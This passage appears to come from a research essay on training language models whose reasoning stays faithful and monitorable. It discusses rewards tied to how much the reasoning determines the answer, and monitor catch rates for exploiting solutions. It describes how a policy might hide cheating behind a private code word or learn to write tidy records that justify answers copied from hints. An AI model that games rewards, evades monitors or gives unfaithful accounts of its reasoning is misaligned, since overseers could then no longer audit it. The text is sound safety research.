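Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the shopping problem, and one of them miscalculates the notebooks and answers 26. If 26 has a probability of 0.90 after that reasoning and 0.02 after each of the others, the average is 0.24. For a one-token output, the reward is log(0.90/0.24), or about 1.32. If the policy had copied 26 from a hint, the answer might have a probability of 0.90 whatever the reasoning, and the reward would be 0. The miscalculated solution is unsound but earns a high reward because its answer depends on its reasoning. The full method limits the highest rewards, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

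A policy could raise this reward by inventing a private code, such as always writing "carefully" before it cheats. To discourage this, the method penalises the policy for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. It also doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the policy has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

With this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the exploiting solutions, up from 1.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In a control that rewarded longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9% of the exploiting solutions at about the same reasoning length, so longer text explains little of the gain. For the model that had learned to be brief, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but on AIME it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

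### A required format for the final record only

PRoSFI suggests a compromise, because its prover checks only the final record. The free reasoning before that record can contain wrong turns, guesses and hints without direct penalty, so training puts less pressure on the policy to hide them.

This removes the direct pressure, but some indirect pressure remains. GRPO's advantage also applies to the free reasoning, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede a passing record. Korbak and colleagues describe another indirect pressure. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the final output, training the output to look good can also change the style of the reasoning.

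That second effect may be weaker with a formal checker than with a judge that responds to tone, because a prover's verdict doesn't depend on how the steps sound. But a policy that learns to write only tidy deductions in its record could start writing its free reasoning the same way. A developer could apply the record's reward only to the record's tokens, but the same network would still write both, so the habit could still spread. The checker's reward would also no longer train the free reasoning directly.

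In PRoSFI, the judge found far more sound reasoning after training, which could mean either that the policy had started to reason by valid steps or that it had learned to present its answers that way. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the policy hints before and after training and check how often its free reasoning mentions the hints it uses.

The compromise also makes the record a less reliable account of the model's reasoning. The model may have settled on an answer before it starts the record, which then only has to justify that answer. *Lie to Me* cites a study which found that reasoning models' internal reasoning may be more faithful than their visible output. A developer who deletes the free reasoning after the record passes would therefore lose the text that is more useful to an auditor.

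A program can guarantee a closer link between the record and the answer by calculating the answer from the record instead of accepting the model's own. If the record gives the prices and quantities and the program does the arithmetic, the answer of 28 comes from those steps. *Lie to Me* notes that this approach avoids the faithfulness problem on structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that no one can translate into symbols. Even on structured tasks, the approach shows only how the program got from the record to the answer. The model may still have chosen the steps because they lead to a number it had copied from a hint.
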